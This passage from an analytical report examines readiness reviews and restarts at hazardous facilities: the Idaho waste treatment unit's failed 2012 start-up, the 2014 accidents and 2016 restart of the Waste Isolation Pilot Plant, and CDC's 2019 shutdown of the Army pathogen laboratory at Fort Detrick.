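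Physicists mostly relied on the strength of the original case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the 2008 report's authors, spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. Ord and colleagues are right that no human argument is reliable enough to support such a number as an overall probability. The 2017 article suggests a chance of one in 10 or one in 100 that the safety assessment is in error, and uses this as an upper limit on the risk. This is valid, but the actual risk would equal that limit only if every error led to disaster.

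The dispute therefore depends on how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument failed. Physicists have a better answer than Ord and colleagues allowed. A flaw in one step would not make a dangerous black hole likely, because that would still require extra dimensions of the right size, black holes that do not decay, and some reason why old dense stars have survived. But this answer relies on parts of the same safety case, so the same mistake could affect both. The LHC's safe operation since then doesn't settle the matter either, because it would be the expected result whether the risk was one in a million or far smaller.

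A staged start offers little protection against this kind of hazard, because the disaster could come without any earlier warning. Ellis and colleagues did find one assumption that CERN could test early, which was that collisions at the LHC would behave like the furnace seen at RHIC. A thousand collisions of heavy nuclei would be enough for a first check, and they planned this as one of the first analyses of the heavy-ion programme.

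## The Idaho waste treatment unit, 2012–2023

The contractor and DOE both completed operational readiness reviews (ORRs) of a new waste treatment plant at DOE's Idaho site in early 2012, before anyone had heated the plant to its working temperature. CERN, by contrast, had run most of its collider's magnets at high current before the first beam circulated. The Idaho plant failed during heat-up eight weeks after DOE approved the start, and it did not treat radioactive waste until 2023.

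### What the plant does

From the 1950s until 1992, the Idaho site reprocessed spent nuclear fuel to recover the uranium. The later stages of this work left 900,000 gallons of radioactive liquid, called sodium-bearing waste. It sits in three underground tanks above an aquifer that supplies drinking water to nearly 200,000 people. In 1995 DOE agreed with the state of Idaho to turn the liquid into a solid by the end of 2012.

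The contractor, CH2M-WG Idaho, built the Integrated Waste Treatment Unit to do this by steam reforming. Superheated steam and other gases blow through a vessel of small grains and keep them churning. When liquid waste enters this hot bed, the water boils off and the rest becomes a granular solid, which goes into steel canisters. Coal supplies the heat. A second vessel, fed with coke, breaks down the nitrogen oxides in the gas, which then passes through a cooler, filters and beds of activated carbon that remove mercury.

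The U.S. Department of Energy's *Waste treatment facility passes federal inspection, completes final milestone, begins startup* (2012) gives officials' estimate of seven or eight months for the whole job. Faults are much easier to find and fix before radioactive waste enters the equipment, because staff must maintain it remotely afterward.

### The test that DOE postponed

The original plan included a test that could find such faults. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management of the Startup of the Sodium-Bearing Waste Treatment Facility* (2016), the contractor was to run the plant near its operating temperature on a simulant, a non-radioactive liquid similar in composition to the waste. The plant had to pass the test before DOE declared construction complete.

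In August 2010, DOE dropped that condition and accepted a test with heated nitrogen gas, which used no liquid and reached a much lower temperature. The simulant test moved to the operations phase. The head of DOE's clean-up office told the Deputy Secretary that the nitrogen test, together with experience at other plants, would be enough to show that the unit worked.

That experience was limited. A pilot plant in Colorado, one-tenth the size of the Idaho unit, had made two test runs, one of which was unsuccessful. A commercial plant in Tennessee treated mostly organic and resin waste in a single vessel, and its staff could work on the equipment by hand. Idaho officials later told the auditors that someone should have run a pilot at full scale, or at least half scale.

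Money also influenced the decision. In December 2010, DOE capped construction costs at $571 million, with the contractor paying anything above that, but DOE would reimburse operating costs in full. Several project staff told the auditors that they had been under pressure to declare the plant complete within the cap, and that the original test had seemed too slow and too risky for the budget. Postponing the test meant DOE would pay to fix any problems it revealed.

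An ORR was one of the conditions for declaring construction complete. A successful review would help end the period in which the contractor was liable for overruns, so both sides had a reason to want one soon.

### The reviews of 2012

The contractor declared the plant ready on 27 February 2012 and began its own review the same day, with technical experts from its parent companies. The U.S. Department of Energy's press release *Sodium Bearing Waste Treatment Project* (2012) lists nine pre-start findings, mostly about procedures and documents. The reviewers found no hardware problems, a result the release calls "a monumental achievement".

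DOE's review, with 16 subject experts, ran from 26 March to 6 April and identified a dozen issues. DOE's internal oversight office watched the first week and described it in *Integrated Waste Treatment Unit Federal Operational Readiness Review* (DOE Office of Health, Safety and Security, 2012). The reviewers saw staff move canisters, unload nitrogen and respond to drills that simulated spills, a series of alarms and a fire in the carbon beds.

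The reviewers saw much less of what staff would have to do to start the plant. Under the review's plan, staff only simulated operating the systems that would introduce process hazards. For the start-up procedure, an operator walked through a valve line-up without turning any valves, misidentified one and lost his place. Nobody demonstrated the system that feeds coal and coke to the two vessels, and DOE's team made this a pre-start finding because controls against explosions were missing. The team also agreed to cut short a test of the system that stops the waste feed when gas leaving the cooler gets too hot. The full test would have taken several days, and the contractor's reviewers had recently seen it.

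The most important finding concerned the start-up plan. The contractor's team found no adequate programme for starting the plant in stages while testing equipment, procedures and operators together. The contractor revised the plan, but DOE's team thought it still gave senior managers too little control over testing, including how it would resume after an interruption. The team made this another pre-start finding. DOE accepted the correction and approved the start on 22 April.

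In a report published on 7 June, the oversight office judged the rigour of DOE's review "appropriate for the initial startup of a one-of-a-kind process". The plant failed nine days later.

### What failed during heat-up

The first sign of trouble came on 9 June, while staff were heating the plant without any waste in it. The DOE Office of Health, Safety and Security's *Operating Experience Summary* (2014) describes operators handling several tasks at once amid many alarms, with no instructions on what values to expect for basic quantities such as the coal feed rate. Equipment behaved unexpectedly, and managers continued without finding out why.

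On 16 June, the pressure at the outlet of the second vessel rose until the plant shut itself down automatically. The pressure then rose again and opened a rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts to protect the equipment around it. Gas leaving the cooler reached 205°C and triggered another automatic safety system, which worked. This was apparently the system whose test DOE's reviewers had cut short. The sequence took 1.6 hours.

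The steam reforming process had generated carbon dust, which clogged the filters and caused the event, as Nartker (2014) reports in *DOE, CWI Moving Forward With Next Step of IWTU Startup*. Four other filters, at the clean end of the plant, had been held in place only by their own weight, and the event showed that high pressure could lift them and let solids through. Nobody was hurt, and no radioactive material escaped because none had yet entered the plant. The same failure with waste inside might have carried radioactive dust past the filters.

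The contractor's first analysis covered only 16 June. In August, DOE told it to examine 9 June as well.

### The second round of reviews

The contractor made about 25 modifications to the plant and tried again. Its second review, a readiness assessment, was due to start in January 2014, provided the plant had reached normal temperature and pressure. Technical problems prevented this, so the contractor removed the condition just before the start date, with DOE's approval. The DOE Office of Independent Enterprise Assessments' *Idaho Cleanup Project Integrated Waste Treatment Unit Contractor Readiness Assessment* (2014) notes that this had the benefit of letting reviewers watch staff deal with real faults. But the heating problems continued for another ten days, and the team leader suspended the review until March.

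The contractor's team finished its review on 7 March, and DOE's team started its own four days later. DOE's handbook had suggested about eight weeks between the starts of the two reviews. According to DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Idaho Cleanup Project Integrated Waste Treatment Unit Federal Readiness Assessment* (2014), four days was too little time to understand and resolve the contractor's findings.

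Both reviews also left out fire protection, although the contractor had changed several fire systems and carbon dust had caused the first failure. An observer from the oversight office examined fire protection independently and found aluminium tape on the seals of the feed hoppers, where staff were trying to reduce coal dust leaks. Outside the storage silo room, no instrument measured whether nitrogen was keeping oxygen low enough to prevent an explosion.

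DOE's reviewers made up for some of the gaps. Nobody had ever reviewed the gas-cleaning system while it was running, so the reviewers asked the contractor to heat the carbon beds, although this was not in the review plan. The contractor agreed, and during the heating the plant entered a condition in which its safety rules restricted operation. The operators put it on warm standby. The oversight office thought DOE should have required a running system from the start, and had raised similar concerns after each of the three earlier reviews.

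DOE's team made five pre-start findings. Three were about how operators responded to alarms (Schneider, 2014, *CWI Addressing Results of DOE Assessment at IWTU*), so one of the weaknesses of June 2012 remained after nearly two years of corrective work. The Board questioned how DOE had conducted the assessment and asked it to consider more reviews before any real waste entered the plant. In June 2014, the contractor still believed it could treat all the waste by the end of that year.

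### Redesign, start and cost

During further testing, the nozzles that feed waste into the plant eroded. Engineers fitted a ceramic insert, but it cracked because its parts heated unevenly. They then plated the nozzles with a very hard metal.

Fluor Idaho took over as contractor in 2016 with a four-phase plan to identify the problems, make changes, confirm them through testing, and then run the plant on a small amount of radioactive waste. According to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2019), the cost and schedule of each phase were to depend on the results of the one before. In early 2019, DOE officials hoped to begin the last phase in early 2020. The final major test run ended in late July 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IWTU confirmatory run finishes; DOE targets radioactive ops this fall* (2022).

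The plant began treating undiluted sodium-bearing waste in May 2023. A later issue of Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA Update* reported that the total treated was just over 74,000 gallons, about 8 percent of the waste. At the rate DOE expected in 2012, treating that much would have taken less than three weeks.

In December 2006, DOE approved a budget of $461 million and a start in July 2010. It spent $571 million up to April 2012 and another $416 million by February 2019. ExchangeMonitor's *GAO urges greater scrutiny of major DOE cleanup infrastructure projects* puts the unit's cost at $1.4 billion, about three times the 2006 budget. Idaho also fined DOE for missing its deadlines. By 2019 the fines had reached $6,000 a day, or roughly $180,000 a month, far less than the $4 million a month that DOE had been spending on repairs a few years earlier. A more serious sanction was a halt to DOE's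 shipments of spent fuel to the Idaho laboratory, including one meant for research.

Postponing the simulant test explains only part of this cost. The inspector general concluded that an earlier test would have moved the redesign into the construction phase, when the cap would have limited what taxpayers paid. The redesign would still have been needed. The eleven years between the failure and the unit's start suggest that the process was much harder to get right than expected.

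### Missed evidence or a hidden fault

One explanation for the failure is that the reviewers missed evidence they should have seen. They could have asked how closely the pilot plant resembled the real one. It was a tenth of the size, half its runs had failed, and the demonstration plants behind the design had used natural gas for heat instead of coal. In 2014, DOE's Office of Health, Safety and Security reversed its earlier verdict and described the reviews as "not sufficiently robust" for a first-of-a-kind plant. It thought the demonstrations had not represented what staff would have to do during start-up, and that the operators did not understand how the plant's processes affected one another. The office had hindsight, but its criticism of the demonstrations is fair, because the reviewers could see at the time how few of them involved starting the plant.

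The other explanation is that the engineering was at fault and the problem could appear only in operation. This better explains the carbon dust. Testing a plant with warm nitrogen produces no dust, and reviewers who compared the filters with the drawings would have found them installed as designed. The contractor also concluded from its analysis that the designers had not considered every operating condition. Later events support this explanation too, since the 2014 reviewers knew about the dust and still could not foresee how many years of work remained.

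However, running a plant on harmless material before the readiness review can reveal faults that appear only in operation. DOE had originally planned to do this. In its reply to the inspector general, DOE's clean-up office rejected a recommendation to revise the ORR process, saying that such reviews exist to check safety. But it admitted that it had used the ORR as a substitute for a thorough design review and a final acceptance test, and had missed a chance to find the design problems earlier.

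Neither explanation covers the week between 9 and 16 June. According to the contractor's analysis, the root cause was senior managers' lack of a questioning attitude, combined with a strong desire to get the plant running. The group that oversaw the tests consisted of members of the same management team. The reviewers had noticed this weakness when they objected that the start-up plan had no rules for resuming an interrupted test. The contractor corrected the plan and DOE verified the correction, but seven weeks after the approval, managers continued after an unexplained event. The reviewers had found the right problem, but correcting the plan did not change how managers behaved.

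Running the hot test before the review would also have carried risks. Even without radioactive waste, heating the plant involves high pressure and coal dust that can explode, and the crew must be ready for both. An untried process therefore seems to need two checks, a limited one before the first run on harmless material and a full one afterwards, when reviewers can examine operating records and interview people who have run the plant. DOE's original accelerator order required a similar pair of checks. At Idaho, the full review came first, before the plant had any operating records.

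## The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, 2014–2017

Two accidents closed the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico in February 2014. Unlike the Idaho unit, which failed before any radioactive waste had entered it, WIPP had been burying waste for almost fifteen years. DOE and its contractor took nearly three years to reopen it.

WIPP is the only deep repository in the United States for waste from nuclear weapons work. Workers place containers in rooms cut from a salt bed 2,150 feet underground near Carlsbad. The waste is transuranic, meaning it contains elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium. The site is both a category 2 nuclear facility and a working mine. Nuclear Waste Partnership (NWP) runs it, and DOE's Carlsbad Field Office oversees NWP.

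### Two accidents in nine days

On 5 February 2014 a truck hauling mined salt caught fire with 86 people underground. All got out, but six went to hospital with smoke inhalation and seven more were treated on site. According to the Department of Energy's *Operational Readiness Review for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2016), the root cause was a failure to recognise and control the hazards of an underground fire. Staff had let combustible material build up, and the automatic fire suppression on underground vehicles had been deliberately deactivated. NWP, the site's operating contractor, held its salt trucks to a lower standard than the vehicles that carried waste. Some mine phones did not work, and the reflectors marking the escape routes were obscured.

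Late on 14 February 2014, a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst. It held nitrate salts mixed with a wheat-based absorbent, and the two reacted until the pressure forced off the lid. An air monitor set off an alarm and the ventilation switched automatically to filters, but a small amount of radioactive material leaked past the dampers into the open air. Managers took eight hours to order people to shelter.

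Even a thorough readiness review of the repository would not have opened that drum. The mistake was made at Los Alamos, and perfect handling at WIPP would not have corrected it. The DOE programme that accepts waste for WIPP was supposed to make sure that Los Alamos followed the repository's rules, but had failed to do so. Reviewers could examine that programme, and did so in 2016.

### What had to change before restart

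The contamination forced DOE to filter the mine's exhaust air continuously. That cut the airflow from 425,000 cubic feet a minute to 60,000, which limited how many people could work underground and how much diesel machinery they could use, including the machines that maintain the mine. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (2016) describes three planned upgrades. An interim system would raise the flow to about 114,000 and a supplemental one to about 180,000, both for a limited restart. Disposing of waste while mining new rooms would need a permanent system that could move about 540,000 cubic feet a minute.

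NWP also rewrote the safety basis because investigators had found weaknesses in the old one. Speakers at the WM2016 Conference (2016), a waste management meeting, described the new analysis as the first at any DOE site to follow the department's 2014 standard. DOE tightened its criteria for accepting waste, and staff had to recheck the chemistry of the waste in containers they had already certified.

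NWP also upgraded the emergency centre at the site, added a backup in Carlsbad, and installed a system that tracks people underground and lets controllers speak to them directly. It put automatic extinguishers on waste-handling vehicles, retrained the workforce, and rehearsed for two months with simulated waste.

### A restart date with almost no chance

In February 2015 DOE approved a plan to restart limited disposal by March 2016, at a cost of $242 million. According to DOE's own risk analysis, the chance of meeting that date was less than 1 percent. Officials in the clean-up office told GAO that they had wanted an aggressive goal. They described the schedule as aggressive to senior decision-makers but left out the odds, because they did not think senior managers would understand the terminology of confidence levels. A chance of less than 1 percent is easy to understand, and a manager who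 had heard it might have chosen another date.

The main causes of delay were not surprises either. NWP had listed all three as risks, and underestimated each one:

- It allowed up to six months in case DOE required the safety basis to meet the new standard. DOE did, and the work took seven months longer.
- It allowed three months for trouble with ventilation parts. They arrived damaged, which cost about four months.
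- It allowed six weeks for a late accident investigation report. Acting on the report's recommendations took three months.

In January 2016 DOE moved the restart to December and raised the recovery budget by about $2 million, to $244 million. Because DOE had to staff and maintain the plant for longer than planned, it also raised the fiscal year 2016 budget for these base operations by $61.6 million, or 47 percent. The total increase was about $64 million, which leaves out the last three months of the delay because the fiscal year ended in September.

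DOE's independent oversight office studied the site's safety record from May 2014 to May 2015 and concluded that pressure to meet the first deadline, March 2016, had contributed to poor safety practices. When DOE abandoned that date in July 2015, one reason it gave was the time needed to correct those practices.

DOE's manager for WIPP operations estimated an 80 percent chance of meeting the new date. But the plan scheduled both readiness reviews last, after the new safety basis, the training and the rehearsals, so any delay in that work would leave less time for the reviews.

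### The two reviews of 2016

| | Contractor's review | DOE's review |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3–14 October | 14 November–2 December, with a week's break |
| Objectives met | 24 of 29 | 17 of 24 |
| Objectives partly met | 5 | 2 |
| Objectives not met | 0 | 5 |
| Pre-start findings | 7 | 21 |
| Post-start findings | 5 | 15 |

Frank McCoy, of the engineering company AECOM, led the contractor's team of 15. The Department of Energy's *CORR Final Report for the Commencement of Contact-Handled Waste Emplacement at WIPP* records that they read more than 650 documents, held more than 250 interviews and watched more than 100 activities. Some of what they saw was alarming, given the mine's recent fire. In exercises, people underground consistently failed to evacuate at once, and their procedure required them to wait until they could see smoke before putting on breathing protection. During a simulated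 release in June, control room staff forgot to switch the room to filtered air. Workers also doubted that the emergency notification equipment would alert them.

When the review ended, the contractor, NWP, still had to meet three prerequisites, all connected with fire protection, and finish several other jobs on its list of open items. McCoy's team concluded that work could proceed safely once NWP had completed the list and corrected the pre-start findings.

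DOE drew its team from its other clean-up sites and two support contractors. The team reviewed all seventeen core requirements and watched crews move simulated waste from the delivery dock to a mock disposal room. It put its rule for sorting findings in writing, as the Board had demanded after HB-Line. The rule had six questions, such as whether a fault reduced the margin of safety or took the plant outside its safety basis, and a "yes" to any of them made the fault a pre-start finding.

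### What the contractor's team had missed

DOE's 21 pre-start findings fell into seven areas:

| Area | Pre-start findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waste acceptance | 4 | Incomplete procedures for checking waste before burial |
| Fire protection | 3 | No approved fire suppression yet on some vehicles |
| Radiation protection | 3 | Gaps in some technicians' knowledge |
| Nuclear safety and engineering | 3 | No formal check of the safety analysis after a large roof fall |
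| Industrial safety and hygiene | 3 | Expired gas used to calibrate the rescue team's instruments |
| Emergency preparedness | 2 | No first-aider on hand for some underground work |
| Management, operations and training | 3 | No staged approach in the start-up plan |

Several of these findings repeated the failures of 2014. The truck that burned that year was not a waste vehicle, and nearly three years later NWP had still not finished installing the fire suppression that the new safety basis required on non-waste vehicles. Reviewers repeatedly saw vehicles parked on the wrong side of the tunnels, contrary to the escape plan. The contractor's team had already made this a pre-start finding because the vehicles hid the escape markers.

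At least two other findings repeated problems the contractor's team had reported, the unreliable notification system and the gaps in radiation technicians' knowledge. NWP had made a temporary fix for the first, and its correction of the second did not work. DOE's team found that several such problems had come back after the corrections were verified as complete, and blamed the short time between the two reviews.

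In other cases the contractor's reviewers had seen the problem and let it pass. They thought the waste-tracking database should count as safety software and so face stricter controls, but only DOE's team made a finding about it. The contractor's reviewers also accepted the start-up plan, which DOE's team rejected because it did not include graded steps toward unrestricted operation. Reviewers at Idaho had made much the same complaint four years earlier.

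DOE's conditions for the restart also included fixing three radiation protection problems that the contractor's team had classed as post-start, meaning they could be fixed after the restart. At HB-Line, by contrast, managers had reclassified pre-start issues as post-start.

### The roof

The contractor's team rated mine safety and roof control as satisfactory, with no findings, although several workers told the team they were worried about the stability of parts of the mine and about management's commitment to fixing them. DOE's review left out most of this subject because its scope excluded work that had continued since the accidents, including general roof maintenance. On this subject, it covered only the route to the next disposal area, Panel 7, and the rooms there.

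The exclusion has some logic, since a crew that has been bolting the roof every week doesn't need to prove it can start. But the work had continued with a fraction of the normal airflow, and part of the roof had fallen. The fall was larger than the safety analysis had assumed, so NWP should have begun a formal check of whether the analysis was still adequate. DOE's reviewers found that NWP had not done so.

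Specialists from the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal mine regulator, had examined the roof work in October but had not delivered their report when DOE's review ended. The review team therefore reached its conclusion without findings from the people best qualified to judge the mine. It could only recommend that NWP act on the report when it arrived and that the field office assess the roof work soon after the restart.

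Panel 7 was not ready. Workers still had to mill the floor in a highly contaminated area, remove equipment, add roof bolts and sort out the power supply for lighting. DOE's reviewers noted that neither the contractor's findings nor its list of open items covered this work as a whole.

### DOE's own office

DOE's team also reviewed the department's own staff, and the field office did poorly. Only 12 of the 40 people in its technical qualification programme were fully qualified, and the mine operations overseer post was vacant. The team made one pre-start finding and five post-start findings about the field office. Another post-start finding was that headquarters had not finished many of the corrective actions the accident investigators had asked for.

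The start-up approval authority, Jeffrey Carswell, acted for the field office's manager, Todd Shrader. The field office would therefore decide on the restart, although it was one of the organisations under review and was also responsible for the schedule. As a partial safeguard, the review team recommended that its own members check the contractor's corrections alongside the field office, instead of leaving that to line management.

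### Pressure on the review

Thanksgiving fell in the middle of DOE's review. The team later listed its lessons, advising against splitting a review around a holiday week because of "external pressure" and the wish to start by a certain date. It also wanted more time between the declaration of readiness and the start of the review. On 14 November, the day the reviewers began work, the field office's manager was still briefing his staff on his endorsement of NWP's readiness. NWP had approved major rewrites of many training programmes only a week earlier, and it had revised many procedures after sending copies to the team, so reviewers spent much of their effort working out what had changed.

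The pressure does not seem to have softened the findings. The team reported 21 pre-start findings three weeks before a public deadline, and no member recorded a dissent. The pressure did more harm to the preparation, because NWP was still writing the procedures and programmes when the reviewers came to check them.

It may also have affected the overall verdict. The Board's 1992 principle was that a review confirms readiness that managers have already achieved. At WIPP, five of 24 objectives were unmet, and 18 earlier items were still open in addition to the new findings. Some of those 18 were formalities, such as the approval itself, but others were substantial, such as fire suppression in the parts of the mine with the most combustible material. DOE's handbook told teams to consider whether findings on this scale mean that a facility was never ready. The team instead concluded that the plant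 could restart safely once NWP had corrected everything on the two lists. That was defensible, because most of the faults were specific and operators had performed well in the demonstrations. But it left NWP three or four weeks to make the corrections if DOE was to keep its December date.

### Closing the findings

The team issued its report on 8 December. Shrader said December was still the goal but DOE would take longer if safety required it, while watchdog groups warned against rushing (Phys.org, *Feds*, 2016). By 15 December DOE had signed off on six of the 21 corrections, according to Weapons Complex Monitor, a trade newsletter. Ed Westbrook, who had led the review, said at a public meeting that some of the rest needed only paperwork.

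The next day the state regulator, NMED, approved a return to normal operations after its own inspection and asked DOE to confirm that the pre-start work was complete (NMED, 2016). A member of the Board's staff visited on 21 and 22 December to observe the closure of findings (Battaglia and Winters, *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) Report for December 2016*).

DOE approved the restart on 23 December 2016, and workers placed the first waste underground on 4 January 2017. If the count on 15 December was complete, DOE signed off on the other 15 corrections in about eight days. Several of the findings were about people's knowledge and habits, and eight days is too short to show that those had changed, especially since the same weaknesses had persisted after a round of corrections that autumn. The pace doesn't prove that anyone cut corners, because NWP had been working on all the corrections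 at once and DOE's sign-off was the last step.

### After the restart

Weapons Complex Monitor's *Contractor Winnows Down Post-Start Punch List at WIPP* (2017) reported that NWP was still working through the post-start findings in February, as the rules allowed. One finding was that NWP had too few qualified people in some critical areas for the work it planned in 2017. The reviewers also noticed that several maintenance managers were temporary and due to leave that year. Staffing remained a problem, and in a later report on the plant, GAO recommended that DOE analyse its options for dealing with vacancies.

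Work on the permanent ventilation system, which WIPP needed for full operation, went worse than the restart. DOE first planned to finish the system by the end of 2018. GAO warned in 2016 that DOE had chosen the design without a reliable comparison of costs. Two contractors had assessed the options using different airflows and different rules about what to count, and their estimates of the lifetime cost ranged from $369 million to $3.45 billion. Leone (2022), in *DOE must do better managing risk on WIPP ventilation project, GAO finds*, reports that the cost rose far above an initial estimate of $288 million and that the start slipped from 2023 to 2026. The readiness review could not have warned of the increase or the delay because it had no reason to examine a system that had not been built.

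The review warned about the long-term condition of the mine. The reviewers recommended one strategy to coordinate roof work, mining and disposal, which were competing for the same air, equipment and people. Because this was a recommendation and not a finding, the restart did not depend on it. In 2025 GAO found that much of the plant's important infrastructure was decades old, although DOE expects to use it until the 2080s, and that DOE had no clear way to encourage or evaluate the contractor's long-term planning.

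## The US Army's infectious disease laboratory, 2019–2020

In 2019, work on dangerous pathogens stopped at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a public health agency in another department of government, decided when that work could resume. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, by contrast, the official who approved the restart belonged to the office responsible for the schedule.

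### How the United States regulates dangerous pathogens

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 drew attention to who could obtain such organisms, according to the National Academies. CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program under a law Congress passed in 2002. A laboratory must register before it may possess, use or transfer any of the "select agents and toxins" on the programme's list. Gizmodo Australia counted 67 of them in 2019, including anthrax, ricin and the SARS virus. Registration covers particular agents in particular rooms, and a laboratory must apply for an amendment to change either.

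Inspectors rate each breach of the rules, called a departure, by severity. The most urgent departures require immediate action, and the others require a written response by a deadline. Lesser "general concerns" need no response. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, repeated departures can lead to enforcement. The programme can suspend a laboratory's registration, or revoke it if the laboratory will not or cannot meet the rules. It issued 194 final inspection reports in 2018, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2019 SA Grams* (2019).

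Laboratories use four biosafety levels to match their precautions to the organism. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in. Level 3 rooms have surfaces that staff can seal and decontaminate, and workers wear respirators around infected animals. Level 4 is for microbes that CDC calls "dangerous and exotic", such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses, and staff at Fort Detrick wear full protective suits when working with them. The U.S. Army (2020) describes the institute as the only military laboratory equipped for level 4.

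### The first shutdown and restart

In May 2018 a storm flooded the steam plant that sterilised the laboratory's wastewater. CDC inspectors visited on 21 and 22 May, and on 30 May the laboratory stopped some of its select agent work. Records released under the Freedom of Information Act show that CDC suspended the laboratory's registration on 28 June, but the extent of the suspension is redacted. When CDC asked which agents might have been involved, the laboratory listed 15 select agents, going back to June 2015, when one pump was already leaking.

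The laboratory proposed to restart in phases. Level 3 rooms would reopen first, with modified procedures to compensate until a new chemical system could treat the wastewater. CDC visited in September 2018 to read the training records, interview staff who had taken the training, examine the new procedures and tour the rooms, and returned in October. By early January 2019 the level 3 rooms were operating under the modified procedures, and the laboratory expected to open level 4 space, probably one of its three suites, once the chemical system was running.

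On 24 January the laboratory sent CDC its evidence for the chemical system:

- records of performance tests on the equipment;
- a trial of the system against bacterial spores, which are hard to kill;
- a new operating procedure and a risk assessment for it;
- updated biosafety, security and emergency plans;
- a signed statement from the official responsible for compliance.

CDC had already found the laboratory's answers inadequate twice, in August and November. As the regulator, CDC ruled on each correction itself, whereas under DOE's 2010 order line management approved the corrections to a review's findings. CDC accepted the last correction in early February.

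### What inspectors found in 2019

Seven weeks later a CDC team returned for three days and found that the restarted work was not being done safely. A worker had repeatedly leaned or stepped into a room of infected monkeys without a respirator while colleagues in respirators handled a monkey on the necropsy table. The inspectors recorded this as an airborne exposure to a select agent and demanded immediate action. They concluded from video of staff at work that the laboratory's checks on whether staff had understood their training were ineffective.

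They also found a gap in the evidence that CDC had accepted in February. The January tests had validated the chemical system before it was used, but the laboratory had no way to confirm that it still worked as intended. Nobody was checking that the bleach kept its strength during up to ten days in storage, that the pump ran at its validated rate, or that the treated water contained enough bleach before it left the mixing tanks. Readiness reviewers at DOE sites look for this weakness when they ask whether a plant has a programme for regularly testing its safety equipment.

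The laboratory had known about the March visit since January, but CDC announced the next one by email on a Sunday evening, saying inspectors would arrive at nine the following morning, 3 June. The inspectors found that staff had deliberately propped open a door while moving a large amount of biohazardous waste out of an animal room, which meant contaminated air could reach people who wore no respirators. Staff had also kept contaminated protective clothing in open bags outside the secured area, and the laboratory had no accurate inventory record for one toxin. Walls and ceilings had cracks that should have been sealed. Some door signs lacked the current entry and exit procedures, a repeat of an earlier finding.

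One of the inspectors' general concerns, the rules on protective equipment, helps to explain the others. The laboratory had changed these rules several times in twelve months, and they differed between buildings. Taking the equipment off now involved several steps and washing hands in more than one room, and mistakes in taking it off had become more common since earlier inspections. The modified procedures were meant to make up for a broken plant, but they also gave workers more chances to make mistakes. CDC had a part in this, since one of its officials had written in July 2018 about points on protective equipment for the laboratory to consider. The Board warned in 1992 that reviewers who help to design a remedy are badly placed to judge it.

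### The order to stop and the return to work

The laboratory reported breaches of containment on 1 July and 11 July 2019. The details are blacked out in CDC's copies, but The Independent describes both leaks caused by mechanical failures in the new wastewater system and rule violations by staff. On 12 July CDC ordered the laboratory to stop all select agent work in the areas concerned until it had investigated the root cause of each breach and submitted the results. The laboratory replied three days later. On 18 July CDC suspended the laboratory's registration (Army Times, *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine*, 2019).

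CDC required proof suited to each fault in the June findings. A photograph or work order would be enough for a sealed crack. For the propped door, the laboratory had to describe how it would ensure that staff followed the written procedures, and confirm that it had trained them. The second kind of proof is much weaker, because the laboratory had already trained its staff before the March exposure.

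This time CDC inspected the laboratory again, in November 2019, and allowed the highest-risk work to resume case by case (Roll Call, *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say*, 2020), rather than accepting documents and then restoring everything. Army leaders and CDC reviewed and approved each set of studies. After another visit, CDC restored the full registration in a letter of 27 March 2020, a little over eight months after the suspension. By then the laboratory had done four months of limited work, so inspectors could observe how people worked with real pathogens, evidence that reviewers of the Idaho plant lacked in 2012.

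The U.S. Army later stated that employees had never been at risk and that nobody had detected infectious agents outside containment areas. CDC's findings are consistent with the claim about containment, but the claim about employees is hard to reconcile with the exposure that CDC recorded in March 2019, unless the Army meant only the July breaches.

### The effect on research

According to WFMD's *USAMRIID To Resume Partial Research At Its Labs*, staff were working with the Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause plague and tularemia when the order came. The stoppage therefore affected a planned test of a treatment in macaques infected with Ebola virus, which ABC7 says the institute had announced earlier that year. It also created uncertainty about the laboratory's part in a $22 million project to develop antibody treatments for four lethal viruses. The Albert Einstein College of Medicine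 in New York led the project and had received the money only that April, according to the Frederick News-Post's *Effect of USAMRIID shutdown on research at Fort Detrick unclear*.

The shutdown's effect on research is hard to estimate because the laboratory also had funding problems at the time. The Pentagon had withheld about 71 percent of the $104 million that this laboratory and another Army laboratory in Maryland were due in fiscal year 2020, because of alleged financial mismanagement. Some projects might have slowed down even without the shutdown.

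Work on the new coronavirus continued throughout because the virus was not on the select agent list, although it is a level 3 organism according to the U.S. Army's *Unique Army lab answers nation's call in supporting COVID-19 response*. In early 2020, staff therefore needed CDC's case-by-case approval to study plague but not the new pandemic virus, even though the inspectors' complaints about training and respirators applied to both. CDC's power to stop work depended on whether an organism was listed, and the list did not yet reflect the new virus's hazard.

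### Boston University's laboratory

The Fort Detrick laboratory had operated for decades, whereas Boston University had to get permission for a new laboratory, the National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories, in a densely populated part of the city.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the Boston biolab, approved it in February 2006, and Miller's *NIH OKs embattled Boston biolab* gives August 2008 as the planned completion date. By the time of the approval, a federal assessment had considered a total failure of containment at biosafety level 4 and found the risk to the neighbourhood negligible, and the state had approved a separate report. Residents were not persuaded, and in May they sued to make NIH stop the funding. Miller's *Boston biolab plan will be reassessed* reports that the university and NIH then agreed to a second, much broader assessment, with construction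 already under way.

The contractors finished in September 2008, at a cost of $200 million, and NIH finished the new assessment in July 2012. According to *NIH*, a Boston University news article, an earthquake that destroyed the building would have about a one-in-a-million chance of infecting any member of the public for three of the four pathogens studied, and a chance of up to one in 10,000 for Rift Valley fever virus. An undetected or unreported needlestick injury to a worker was much more likely, at between once in 100 years and once in 10,000 years. NIH also compared the site with suburban and rural ones and found minimal differences.

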